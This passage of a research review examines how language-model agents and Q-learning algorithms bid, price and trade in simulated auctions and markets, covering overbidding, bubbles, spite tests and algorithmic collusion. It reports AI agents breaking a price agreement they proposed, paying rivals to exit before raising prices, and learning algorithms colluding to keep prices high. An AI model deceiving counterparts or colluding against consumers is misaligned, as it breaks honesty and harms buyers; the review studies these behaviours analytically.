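| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
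| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

This is overbidding, since a bidder could have avoided every loss by never bidding more than 20. If the values in these auctions came from the same range and averaged 24.5, the winning first-price bid with seven bidders averaged about 30, which is more than the item could have been worth.

GPT-4o's shading by a fixed proportion may also explain these losses. The noise in each estimate ran from −20 to 20, so the highest of n estimates exceeds the true value by 20(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven. If the bidder with the highest estimate won, the average winning bid was about three quarters of that estimate at every group size. Shading by a quarter was not enough, and it fell further short as more bidders joined. If so, GPT-4o lost money because it failed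 to correct its estimates, not because it wanted to hurt rivals.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) also finds a winner's curse in common-value auctions where ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid against programmed opponents. Some opponents stood in for human bidders, and others played the equilibrium strategy. The language models shaded their bids, but when their estimates were high they still bid too aggressively and suffered from the curse. When their estimates were low, they didn't allow enough for the chance that the true value was higher. Seeing the results of earlier auctions made the curse less severe.

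The study also found that the equilibrium strategy may not be the best reply to a language model that bids aggressively. In Avery and Kagel's auction, for example, a bidder who sees the number x earns x − 2.5 from any win against a rival who sees y and bids y + 2.5. The bidder should therefore bid high enough to win every time if x is above 2.5, and stay out if it is lower. A bidder who sees a 2 and makes the equilibrium bid of 4 wins only when the rival's number is below 1.5, and then loses 0.5.

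### Paying too much for shares

In an asset market, a buyer can resell what it buys, so it can profit from paying more than an asset's fundamental value (the value of the income the asset will produce) if someone else will soon pay even more.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) told language models to maximise their earnings and had them trade shares over 20 rounds. In most markets, all 20 traders were copies of the same model. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. A fixed buyout at the end kept this value constant. A trader who paid 28 for a share would receive an average dividend of 0.7 in the next round, while 28 in cash would earn 1.4. The purchase would match holding cash only if the share price rose by 2.5% in that round.

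Averaged across all the models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, but the models differed greatly. Ouyang and Sui measured mispricing by the average squared gap between the price and 14. It was 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) and 106.0 for GPT-4o mini (July 2024), which means the price was typically more than 10 away from 14. It was only 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 (December 2024). Gemini also improved, from 49.7 for 2.0 Flash to 0.25 for 2.5 Flash Lite (2025).

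The traders expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise, their forecasts of the return over the next ten rounds were about 6 percentage points higher. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, they wrote in their notes about following the trend and selling before it ended. Such a trader overpays because it is too optimistic about resale, which is a different error from misreading an auction's payment rule.

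Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied forecasts without any trading. Six agents predicted the price of an asset with a fundamental value of 60 for 50 periods, and earned more when their predictions were more accurate. The experiment's formula turned these predictions into a price:

price now = (average prediction for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone predicts 60 and 98 if everyone predicts 100, so high predictions nearly come true. In earlier experiments with people, five of six such markets had bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

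Of the 15 models tested, o3-mini (January 2025), o3 (April 2025), Qwen3-14B (April 2025) and OLMo 3 7B Think (November 2025) produced a bubble in every run. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Seven models had no bubbles but did not settle reliably on the fundamental value of 60. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) stayed at or very near it. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that older language models also formed fewer bubbles than people.

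Models did not always behave the same way in a mixed market as they did among their own copies. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, only two of which formed bubbles among their own copies, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs. They also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. It first predicted 60, then identified a trend in the price and started to predict what the other agents would do. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini in the same position also abandoned 60, but it switched more slowly and earned only 320.

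## Do language models give up profit to win or to stay ahead of rivals?

Most of the costly bids described so far came from misjudging the rules, the item or the market, so they reveal little about whether a language model would give up profit to keep a rival from doing well. A better test makes the model choose between earning more itself and leaving a rival with less. Models might give up profit to get ahead unprompted, or only when the prompt tells them to win or to come first, and these two possibilities need separate evidence.

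### Paying to lower a rival's score

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose among four options, each awarding points to the model and to a rival model. They used three sets of options. The table lists the points as (self, rival). The last three columns give the spite weight α above which an agent would prefer each option to the one before it.

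| Set | A | B | C | D | B over A | C over B | D over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 7) | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | (−3, −5) | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (5, 7) | (4, 1) | (2, −2) | (−1, −6) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Third | (5, 9) | (4, 1) | (1, −2) | (−3, −4) | 1/8 | 1 | 2 |

In the second set, an agent that moves from A to B gives up 1 point and its rival loses 6, so the move is worthwhile if 6α is more than 1. Moving from B to C, the agent gives up 2 points and its rival loses 3. Moving from C to D, the agent gives up 3 and its rival loses 4. An agent that cares only about its own points (α = 0) picks A. An agent with α = 0.5 picks B, one with α = 0.7 picks C, and one with α = 1 picks D.

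Each conversation had three turns. The model first chose an option. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a small or a large margin, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it which option the rival had picked and let it change again. The researchers supplied the rival's moves themselves rather than having a real rival play. They ran 896 conversations for each set, one for each combination of 56 model-rival pairings, four score reports and four possible rival moves.

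Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn in the first set and kept choosing it in the second. A single spite weight, α, would have to lie between 1/5 and 2/3 to produce both choices. Llama 4 Maverick showed the most spite. In the second set it moved from moderate options to ones that greatly reduced its rival's points and also reduced its own. Choosing C or D in that set requires an α above 2/3. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their choices in response to their rival's, weighing their own points against the gap between the two scores. Grok 3 mini put its own points first.

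Mistral Small 3.2 also chose B reliably, and its stated reason was fairness. Ramamoorthy and colleagues classify Mistral as the most cooperative of the eight models. But in both sets A gives both players more than B does, so B is better only for an agent that dislikes finishing behind.

The remaining model, from the Qwen 3 family, doesn't fit any fixed spite weight. In one conversation in the first set, it started with A and switched to C after an aggressive move by the rival, giving up 4 points to reduce the rival's score by 8. B would have reduced the rival's score by 5 and its own by only 1. B beats C when the spite weight α is below 1, and D beats C when it is above 1. The switch looks more like retaliation, or a poor calculation, than a constant preference for lowering the rival's score.

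### Cues and questionnaires

These choices are weak evidence of what models do unprompted. The points were hypothetical, as are the dollars in most simulated auctions. More seriously, the prompt described a 100-point evaluation before the first choice, and later turns reported who was ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defended B partly by saying that a small lead was "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". A model that thinks the higher score wins is pursuing what it takes to be its goal, and it might choose differently if told that only its own points counted.

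Some of the reported scores also don't measure what their labels suggest. The "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points, so its increase from the first set to the third shows greater sacrifice rather than greater self-interest. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' formula for attention to the gap gives choosing B a score of 1.0 in the first set and 0.8 in the second, so the score falls even if a model chooses B for the same reason in both. The lower scores they report for Claude and DeepSeek in the second set therefore don't establish that these models paid less attention to the gap.

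Arithmetic errors can also look like spite. In one conversation, DeepSeek settled on −3 for itself and −4 for its rival, and described this as a one-point difference in the rival's favour.

The other half of the study adapted four psychological questionnaires. In one, the models rated how much it would bother them if a named rival did better, and average ratings for each pair of models ran from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that GPT-5-mini might be more intelligent. But the models mostly denied envy when asked about it directly, and Gemini was the most modest of the eight on a different questionnaire. The ratings also didn't match the models' choices. GPT-5-mini gave the highest ratings, while Llama 4 Maverick, which made the most spiteful choices, gave moderate ones. The questionnaire items are written as a person describing resentment, and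 a language model can answer in the same voice without acting resentfully.

### Turning down money

The ultimatum game offers another way to measure spite. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder offered a share s gains s by accepting, while the proposer gains 1 − s. With spite weight α, accepting is therefore worth s − α(1 − s), and the responder should accept only if

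s ≥ α/(1 + α).

A responder with a spite weight of α = 1 refuses any share below half. If the lowest share a responder will accept is s, its spite weight is at most s/(1 − s). The weight may be lower, because the responder may also refuse offers it considers unfair.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) put six models in both roles with sums from $10 to $10,000. Their prompts were short and didn't mention an evaluation or a contest. The last column applies the formula to their averages.

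| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted | Highest α this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 0.57 |

GPT-5 mini, the only model in both studies, accepted almost any offer in one of them. An agent with an α of 0.002 would pick A in all three sets of options above. But in one conversation from the study by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, GPT-5 mini rejected A because its rival would get more, which implies an α of at least 1/5. The most obvious difference between the studies is that only one prompt described an evaluation.

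Spite cannot explain why the two models that refused the most money as responders were also the most generous proposers, because a proposer with α = 0.88 would rather both sides get nothing than have an offer of 62% accepted. The models' own explanations suggest that they made high offers to avoid refusal. Mistral 7B, for instance, advised offering $9 out of $10 to make acceptance more likely. People typically offer between 40% and 50%, so an offer of 90% gives up far more than necessary.

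Models also treated their own money differently from a user's. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself against another AI for $10, but suggested offering about 20% when it advised a person in the same position. An experiment that gives a model its own money may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would bid for a client.

Selfish advice can also lose money. When GPT-5 mini advised a client on how much of $10 to offer another person, it suggested roughly 3.5%. If people refuse offers below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, the client would end up with nothing.

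### Helping at a cost

A proposer's generosity can be a poorly judged attempt to avoid refusal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game that removes this motive. Each agent must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. An agent that investigates another's case has k deducted from its payoff and gives up a safe reward of 0.35 for its own work.

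In the version that best isolates incentives, a scripted partner always makes good use of the help. Success is worth 1 in total, and the helper receives a share s of it. Helping therefore pays the helper only if

s > 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10 and s = 0.25, for example, helping lowers the agent's payoff by 0.20 and raises its partner's by at least 0.75. Neither a profit-seeking agent nor a spiteful one would help, so an agent that does must value its partner's gain, which means its α is negative.

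OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like a profit-seeker. It never helped when helping would slightly reduce its payoff and always helped when helping would slightly increase it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping reduced its payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so the two Claude models had not misread the game. In their written reasons, the Claude models sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option.

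Fable 5 was much less helpful in the full game, where it had no scripted partner. It looked into the other agent's case in 55.6% of episodes when its only loss was the forgone reward, and in only 5.6% when k was 0.15. The wording may have mattered too. Developers train models to prevent harm, and a prompt about an "unsafe" option could trigger that training where a prompt about a competitor's profit would not.

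### Winning often and earning little

Neither kind of game involves prices, but Visa's simulated market does. Language models play merchants there, and Ahmed and colleagues found that their total profit had a correlation of 0.99 with profit per win and 0.88 with the share of auctions won. Models that won more therefore usually earned more. The models relevant to this question are those that won often at low prices.

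Ahmed and colleagues also ran a learning algorithm in the same market. Its only feedback was whether it had won or lost, so it was in effect rewarded for winning. It won 66.4% of its auctions and made $1.17 on each. GPT-5.5, set to high reasoning and told to maximise total profit, won 77.4% and made $1.20 on each, nearly the same margin as the algorithm that ignored profit.

At its highest reasoning setting, however, GPT-5.5 charged more and still won the same 77.4%, making $1.91 on each, though over three runs instead of ten. An agent that valued winning for its own sake should have used the extra reasoning to win more, so this result suggests that GPT-5.5 had previously misjudged what customers would pay.

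With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 missed about $4.40 of profit per win by charging too little, and at a high reasoning setting it missed about $3.50. The total profit it missed this way still rose, from $3,054 to $5,058, because it won about twice as many auctions (76.0%, up from 36.2%).

The feedback in this market also encourages low prices. A merchant that loses sees the offer that beat it, while one that wins sees its profit but not the next-best offer, so it cannot tell how much more it could have charged. A merchant interested only in profit could therefore settle on prices that are too low because they keep winning.

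### Instructions to come first

In some auction experiments, bidders described as profit-seekers are told to earn more than their rivals. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced AucArena, an auction simulator in which language models with fixed budgets bid on a series of items in ascending-price auctions. In the prompt, each bidder's goal is the highest profit "compared to all other bidders". Every item resells for twice its starting price, and the bidders' estimates of that value are 10% too high.

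An agent that wants to finish first has a reason to keep bidding on items it doesn't want, because this cuts a rival's profit and uses up the rival's budget. The models did little of this. GPT-4 usually raised bids by close to the minimum, and Chen and colleagues noted that GPT-4-Turbo bid sensibly without trying to drain its opponents' budgets. GPT-3.5-Turbo often withdrew while it still had plenty of money. Telling these 2023 models to come first was not enough to produce obviously spiteful bidding.

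GPT-4-Turbo sometimes won more items than human bidders but earned less. When the ten items came up from cheapest to most expensive, it won 5.0 on average and earned $7,525. The human bidders, of whom there were only four, won 3.8 and earned $10,863, because they saved their money for the expensive items. In random order, GPT-4-Turbo again won more items, but it also earned more ($8,713 against $7,238). Bidding to win at the expense of profit should have lowered its earnings in both orders, so poor planning is the likelier explanation for its lower earnings in the first.

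Chen and colleagues also varied the bidders' goals. In auctions of 16 cheap items and 4 expensive ones, two bidders aimed for profit and two aimed to win the most items. With budgets of $30,000, the profit bidders concentrated on the expensive items, which were the most profitable, and the item bidders concentrated on the cheap ones. The item bidders did roughly what theory predicts for an agent that tries to win as many items as it can within a budget. With budgets of $10,000, the profit bidders competed more for cheap items, which left some of the more profitable items to the item bidders.

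The models responded to an instruction to win, but the experiment doesn't show whether it made them pay more for the same item, because Chen and colleagues report the spread of winning bids and not how each group bid at a given value. The two groups also bid against each other, so a change in one group's bids could have come from the other group's behaviour.

### Personas and drained budgets

In *HARBOR*, Jiang, Xiong and Liu (2025) adapted the same simulator to house auctions and kept the instruction to earn more than the other bidders. They gave some agents a persona, such as a first-time buyer or someone looking for a rural home. They measured profit as a percentage of what a bidder would earn by winning every house at its starting price.

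Without a persona, the main agent earned 34.56% against two rivals that had personas. With its own persona, it earned 31.75%, because it concentrated on houses that suited the character and competed less for more profitable ones. The average across all three agents rose from 27.74% to 29.23%, but fell to 21.95% when all three had the same persona. These are averages of five runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. These personas change which houses an agent wants but give it no reason to care what its rivals earn, although high bids for a favourite house could easily look like rivalry.

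In another experiment, the main agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could hurt its rivals directly. Before each bid, it chose one of six actions, including raising the bid to drain a competitor's budget. The prompt also included a note that losing bidders pay nothing and advice against letting competitors win too easily. In one example, Claude was in second place and raised its bid on a house that interested it only moderately, because the house suited the bidder in the lead.

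With the list and the advice, the main agent's profit rose from 26.18% to 35.81%, while its rivals' profit fell from about 25% to about 22%. The main agent knew its rivals' personas in both conditions. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often it chose to drain budgets. The same prompt also told it when to stop bidding, which may explain part of the gain.

Even if a bidder drained a rival's budget deliberately, that would not prove spite. A rival that has overspent on one house bids less for the next, so a bidder interested only in its own profit could also have reason to drain it. An experimenter could separate the two motives by offering the choice again in the last auction of a series, when a rival's remaining budget no longer matters.

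### Competing vending machines

Longer simulations let models find their own ways to compete. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a benchmark called Vending-Bench, in which language models manage simulated vending-machine businesses. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version scores each model by its own bank balance after a simulated year, regardless of what other models earn.

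Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a competitive version of a vending simulation, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

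Profit alone explains Sol's price cut, even though it looks hostile. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin. If the three machines would otherwise have shared the customers equally, and if customers go to the cheapest machine, the cut nearly tripled Sol's profit for as long as the others kept to the agreement. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes two other incidents in Andon Labs' simulations. One model paid its competitors to leave the market and then raised its prices. Claude Opus 4.6 found a competitor short of stock and sold it KitKats at a 75% markup, reasoning, "I can profit from this!" In both cases the model took advantage of its rivals but also gave them something they wanted, money or stock. A strongly spiteful agent would count the rival's benefit as a loss to itself, so it would need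 a larger profit to make the same deal.

### Changing only the objective

None of these experiments changes only the objective. AucArena comes closest, but it compares bidders told to focus on the number of items they win with bidders told to focus on profit relative to others. No group is told to consider only its own profit.

A cleaner experiment would put one model in a single auction against a scripted rival and change one sentence of the prompt. That sentence would be an instruction to maximize the model's profit, its lead over the rival in profit, or its number of wins. If the rival is the profit-seeker from the earlier two-bidder examples, and the prompt includes the rival's range of values and bidding rule, the model doesn't have to guess how the rival bids, and each instruction has a definite best bid.

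| Instruction | First-price, value 0.2 | First-price, value 0.8 | Second-price, value 0.2 | Second-price, value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Largest difference in profit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Most wins | 0.50 or more | 0.50 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |

The second-price auction with a value of 0.2 separates the three instructions most clearly. The other columns help check whether the model is following the objective or just bidding higher because the prompt mentions a rival. An agent maximizing the difference should raise its second-price bid by 0.40 at the low value but by only 0.10 at the high value. There is no reason to expect that pattern from a model that is just bidding more aggressively in general.

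Two more prompts would complete the test. One would describe the rival in competitive language but ask only for the highest profit. If the model understands the task, its bids should match those in the first row, and any increase would measure the effect of the wording. The other would explain the auction but give no objective, to show which aim, if any, the model adopts on its own.

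## How do learning algorithms come to hold bids down and prices up?

A learning algorithm has no prompt to misread, and in most of the experiments below its reward depends only on its own profit, not on its rivals' profits. Even so, some pairs of these algorithms end up charging nearly as much as a monopolist would, or bidding a quarter of what an item is worth to them.

### How Q-learning works

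A Q-learning agent keeps its estimates in a table. Each entry covers the total profit, now and later, from taking one action once and then following the best estimates in the table. After bidding b, the agent updates only the entry for b, by the formula

new Q(b) = (1 − η) × old Q(b) + η × (r + δ × highest Q in the table).

Here r is the profit from the round, δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far a single result moves the estimate.

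Banchio and Skrzypacz use η = 0.05 and δ = 0.99. Suppose an agent that values the item at 1 is bidding in first-price auctions. Its highest estimate is 35.00, for a bid of 0.30, and its estimate for 0.35 is 34.90. It tries 0.35 against a rival that bids 0.30, wins, and earns 0.65. The new estimate for 0.35 is

0.95 × 34.90 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35.00) = 34.92.

This is still below 35.00, so the agent goes back to bidding 0.30. If nothing else in the table changes, the agent needs six such wins before 0.35 becomes its usual bid.

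An agent that always chose the highest estimate might never try 0.35, so it needs its occasional random bids. Programmers usually make these rarer over time. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment. The proof doesn't cover two agents that learn at the same time, because each one's experiments keep changing the other's results.

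### High prices and punishment

In a 2008 study, Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning firms choose how much to produce. The firms produced less than in the one-shot equilibrium, which raised the price. But they cut output further when they had no memory and no interest in future profit. Such firms cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier and have no reason to fear punishment themselves. Calvano and colleagues therefore doubted that the low output was collusion and suspected that the algorithms had failed to learn.

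Their own experiment, published in 2020, measured both the prices that algorithms reach and how they respond to a price cut. Each of two agents sets one firm's price, choosing among 15 prices that run from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium to slightly above the monopoly price. It remembers both firms' prices from the previous period. The table has a row for each of the 225 possible pairs and a column for each of the 15 prices, which makes 3,375 entries. An agent can therefore learn to charge one price after its rival keeps its price up and another after its rival cuts it.

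Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 1,000 sessions for each. Average profits ended between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. In the setting they examined most closely, profits averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

They then forced one of the trained algorithms to cut its price for a single period and let both carry on as they had learned. Suppose both firms are charging 1.78 and one is forced down to 1.58. Under the experiment's demand formula, that firm's profit rises from 0.32 to 0.35 for that period. In the next period both firms charge about 1.55, and the profit of the firm that cut its price falls to about 0.25. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of such tests, the firm lost more from the cut than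 it gained.

When the forced cut is small, both firms next charge even less than the price the researchers imposed. This is good evidence of punishment, because a system that was just drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. Two other tests also support this interpretation. Without memory, the algorithms priced almost competitively. When the discount factor δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit score dropped to 0.16, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for most of what remained.

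### Collusion or a mistake?

The most practical objection is that this learning takes too long. Two algorithms typically needed 850,000 periods, which is more than 2,300 years if firms change prices once a day and about 19 months if they change them every minute. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that they deliberately chose a slow algorithm because it is simple to analyse. They leave the time scale as an open question. Slow learning matters less in advertising, where Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the *New York Times* website alone sells over 25 million ad views a day. That is about a million auctions an hour, though any one advertiser would want only some of them.

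Another objection is that algorithms may charge high prices because they haven't learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on pricing systems that ignore competitors when they estimate demand. Such a system underestimates how many customers a higher price will lose, so it can reach a high price by mistake. In their own experiment, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to each trained algorithm. In about half of the sessions, both firms were already playing their best reply at the prices they charged. On average, an algorithm gave up only 0.2% of its profit, so a rival could have gained very little by exploiting it.

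How much the algorithms explore also affects whether they collude, according to later work reviewed in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026). Calvano and colleagues now distinguish genuine collusion, which relies on punishment, from spurious collusion, which arises when algorithms explore too little. Douglas and colleagues proved in 2024 that a class of simple learning algorithms without any randomness always reaches collusive outcomes in repeated games, while continued random exploration prevents this.

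The distinction matters for working out how to bring prices down, but buyers pay the same high price either way. Rawat also cites a proof by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that prices can approach the monopoly level without threats. In their model, one firm uses a standard learning algorithm and the other maximises its own revenue against it. A regulator that looked only for punishment would miss this case.

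Critics such as Kühn, Tadelis and Schwalbe object that the algorithms in these simulations are not much like the software that firms use. Researchers can't answer this objection with simulations alone, because firms rarely disclose how their software works.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. As Rawat reports, they found that margins rose by an average of 9% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but only stations with competitors nearby saw an increase. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% where both adopted and did not change where only one did.

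Better forecasts of demand should have helped a station with no competitor, and a station whose only competitor still set prices the old way. Neither gained, which suggests that the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They could not see the programs, so the study doesn't show that the stations used Q-learning or punished price cuts.

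Rawat also cites Brown and MacKay's estimate that pricing algorithms raised prices by 10% among large online retailers. Neither study separates the algorithm's effect from the market's as cleanly as a simulation can.

### Low bids without memory

Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms needed memory to keep prices high, but Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bidders without memory can keep bids low in a first-price auction. In their simulations, two Q-learning agents both value the item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each agent keeps one estimate for each bid and learns only what it earned. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions for each format. Both agents ended up bidding 0.95 in the second-price auction, which produced revenue of 0.95, while average revenue in the first-price auction was 0.24.

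The theory of repeated games does not predict this difference. If agents keep bids low by threatening to return to 0.95, Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas require a δ of at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. If they take turns winning, the thresholds are about 0.63 and 0.03, so the second-price auction should be easier to rig. The agents' δ of 0.99 is above all four thresholds, so the theory allows both schemes in both auctions. In any case, an agent without memory cannot take turns or carry out a threat.

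The low bids come from how the agents' estimates change. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 and split the wins. One of them eventually finds that 0.35 wins every time and switches. The other now keeps losing, so its estimate of what 0.30 earns falls and it starts to try other bids. If it also settles on 0.35, the two split the wins again, but each pays more than before.

Each agent's estimate for 0.30 is out of date, because it has not changed since the agent last made that bid. Suppose it stands at 34.90 and the estimate for 0.35 at 35.00. As the agents share wins at 0.35, the estimate for 0.35 falls below 34.90 after about 80 rounds, and 0.30 looks better again. If both agents return to 0.30 at around the same time, the low bid is profitable and they keep making it for a while. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept exploration going for 100 million rounds, the agents moved among several low bids without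 settling on one.

In the second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid when its rival does, so nothing brings the bids back down. If both agents bid 0.95 and one drops to 0.30, the other earns 0.70 by staying at 0.95. In a first-price auction, it would earn only 0.05 by staying but 0.65 by dropping to 0.35. A first-price winner therefore follows its rival down to just above the rival's bid, and the next time the two bid the same amount, that amount is likely to be lower.

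Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others:

- A second-price bidder has a best bid that doesn't depend on its rival, which might be easier to learn. But in auctions where the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, no such best bid exists, and the agents still competed fully when the mixture was close to the second price.
- From a tie at 0.20, any higher bid pays in a second-price auction, but only bids below 0.60 pay in a first-price auction, so random experiments might miss them. The results barely changed when agents could experiment only with the next bid up or down.
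- Second-price bidders might simply never come across the low bids. The researchers started both formats at 0.40 with more exploration, and second-price bids still rose to the top.

When the researchers added an artificial push towards lower bids, second-price bids also ended below the equilibrium, as their own explanation predicts.

The two agents usually do not reach 0.05, the bid that would earn them the most together. A bid of 0.05 rarely wins during random exploration, so their estimate of its value falls early. When the agents could also bid below zero, which amounts to staying out, 0.05 won more often during exploration and they settled on it more often. A third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but they returned when δ rose to 0.999.

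### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. An agent can use this number to work out what every possible bid would have earned, and so update its estimates for all of them after each auction. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, giving agents this information raised first-price bids almost to the competitive level.

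The extra information removes the out-of-date estimate. Once the rival bids 0.35, the agent sees in every round that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it has no reason to go back to 0.30. It also sees the gain from outbidding its rival. If both agents bid b, each earns (1 − b)/2 on average, while a bid one step higher would have earned 0.95 − b. The higher bid is better whenever b is below 0.90. The two are equal at 0.90, where the simulated bids stop. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes that ties at 0.90 and 0.95 are both equilibria of this auction.

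Rawat reviews a similar finding by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that algorithms that update every price at once compete prices down to cost, while those that update one price at a time do not. However, Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that giving bidders more information could backfire if their algorithms have memory, because an agent that can see its rival's bids can also learn to punish the rival for them.

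### Changing the learner

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner repeated the first-price experiment with other settings in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*. They reproduced the low bids, but found that they depended on the starting estimates. Banchio and Skrzypacz start every estimate above any profit an agent could earn, so the agent tries each bid many times before the estimates come down. With a constant rate of exploration, agents that started this way kept returning to low bids, while agents that started from zero reached the equilibrium. Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids close to the equilibrium.

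Bichler and colleagues also paired Q-learning with Exp3, an algorithm that keeps a probability for each bid and raises it when that bid earns a profit. Two Exp3 agents reached the equilibrium quickly, and a Q-learner paired with an Exp3 agent reached it more slowly. Most other pairings also reached it, with some exceptions when Q-learners were paired with two other simple algorithms, UCB1 and ε-greedy. They conclude that collusion is the exception, and that low first-price revenue in real advertising markets may have another cause, such as bidders that maximise return on investment.

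In one experiment, Rawat varied many more settings at once, changing ten features of the market and the algorithm across 1,024 runs with Q-learning agents whose value was fixed at 1. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, not a significant difference. Rawat estimated that with only two bidders, first-price revenue was about 0.06 higher than second-price revenue.

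Rawat's agents began by bidding entirely at random and explored for most of the run. This may explain why their starting estimates made almost no difference, although starting estimates were decisive in Bichler and colleagues' study. Making the agents more patient, by raising δ from 0 to 0.95, still reduced revenue by about 0.13 in first-price auctions and 0.05 in second-price auctions, so Rawat's results support part of the original finding.

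Rawat's results do not support the remedy of showing bidders the winning bid. Agents that updated every bid at once brought in less revenue on average than agents that updated one bid at a time, by about 0.03 in first-price auctions and 0.11 in second-price auctions. Rawat measures these outcomes but does not try to explain them. The averages mix very different settings, so they don't show that Banchio and Skrzypacz were wrong about the setting they studied. But they make it unsafe to assume that the remedy will raise revenue whatever algorithms the bidders use.

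### Learning without regret

An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single bid, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over the same auctions. A regret-minimising algorithm makes the average regret per auction shrink towards zero. Multiplicative weights, a standard example, gives each bid a weight that grows with the profit it would have earned, then picks bids with probability proportional to their weights.

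*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reports a simulation in which two regret-minimizing agents bid for items worth 1 to one of them and 0.5 to the other. If both bid their values in a second-price auction, the higher-value agent wins and pays 0.5. In the simulation, that agent won almost every time but paid only 0.27 on average.

The weaker agent has no reason to bid as much as 0.5. Once its rival always bids more than that, every bid from 0 to 0.5 loses and earns nothing, so the weights of these bids stop changing relative to one another. The agent keeps choosing among all of them, and the average of its bids sets the price. Earlier research found that a long period of random bidding at the start avoids this, because the weaker agent then learns that higher bids sometimes win.

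The first-price auction did better for the seller. The stronger agent tries to lower its bid, but below 0.5 the weaker one can win at a profit, which pushes bids back up, so the price settled close to 0.5. When both agents valued the item at 1, first-price bids slowly approached 1. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, Q-learners with the same values and auction rule kept their bids near 0.24.

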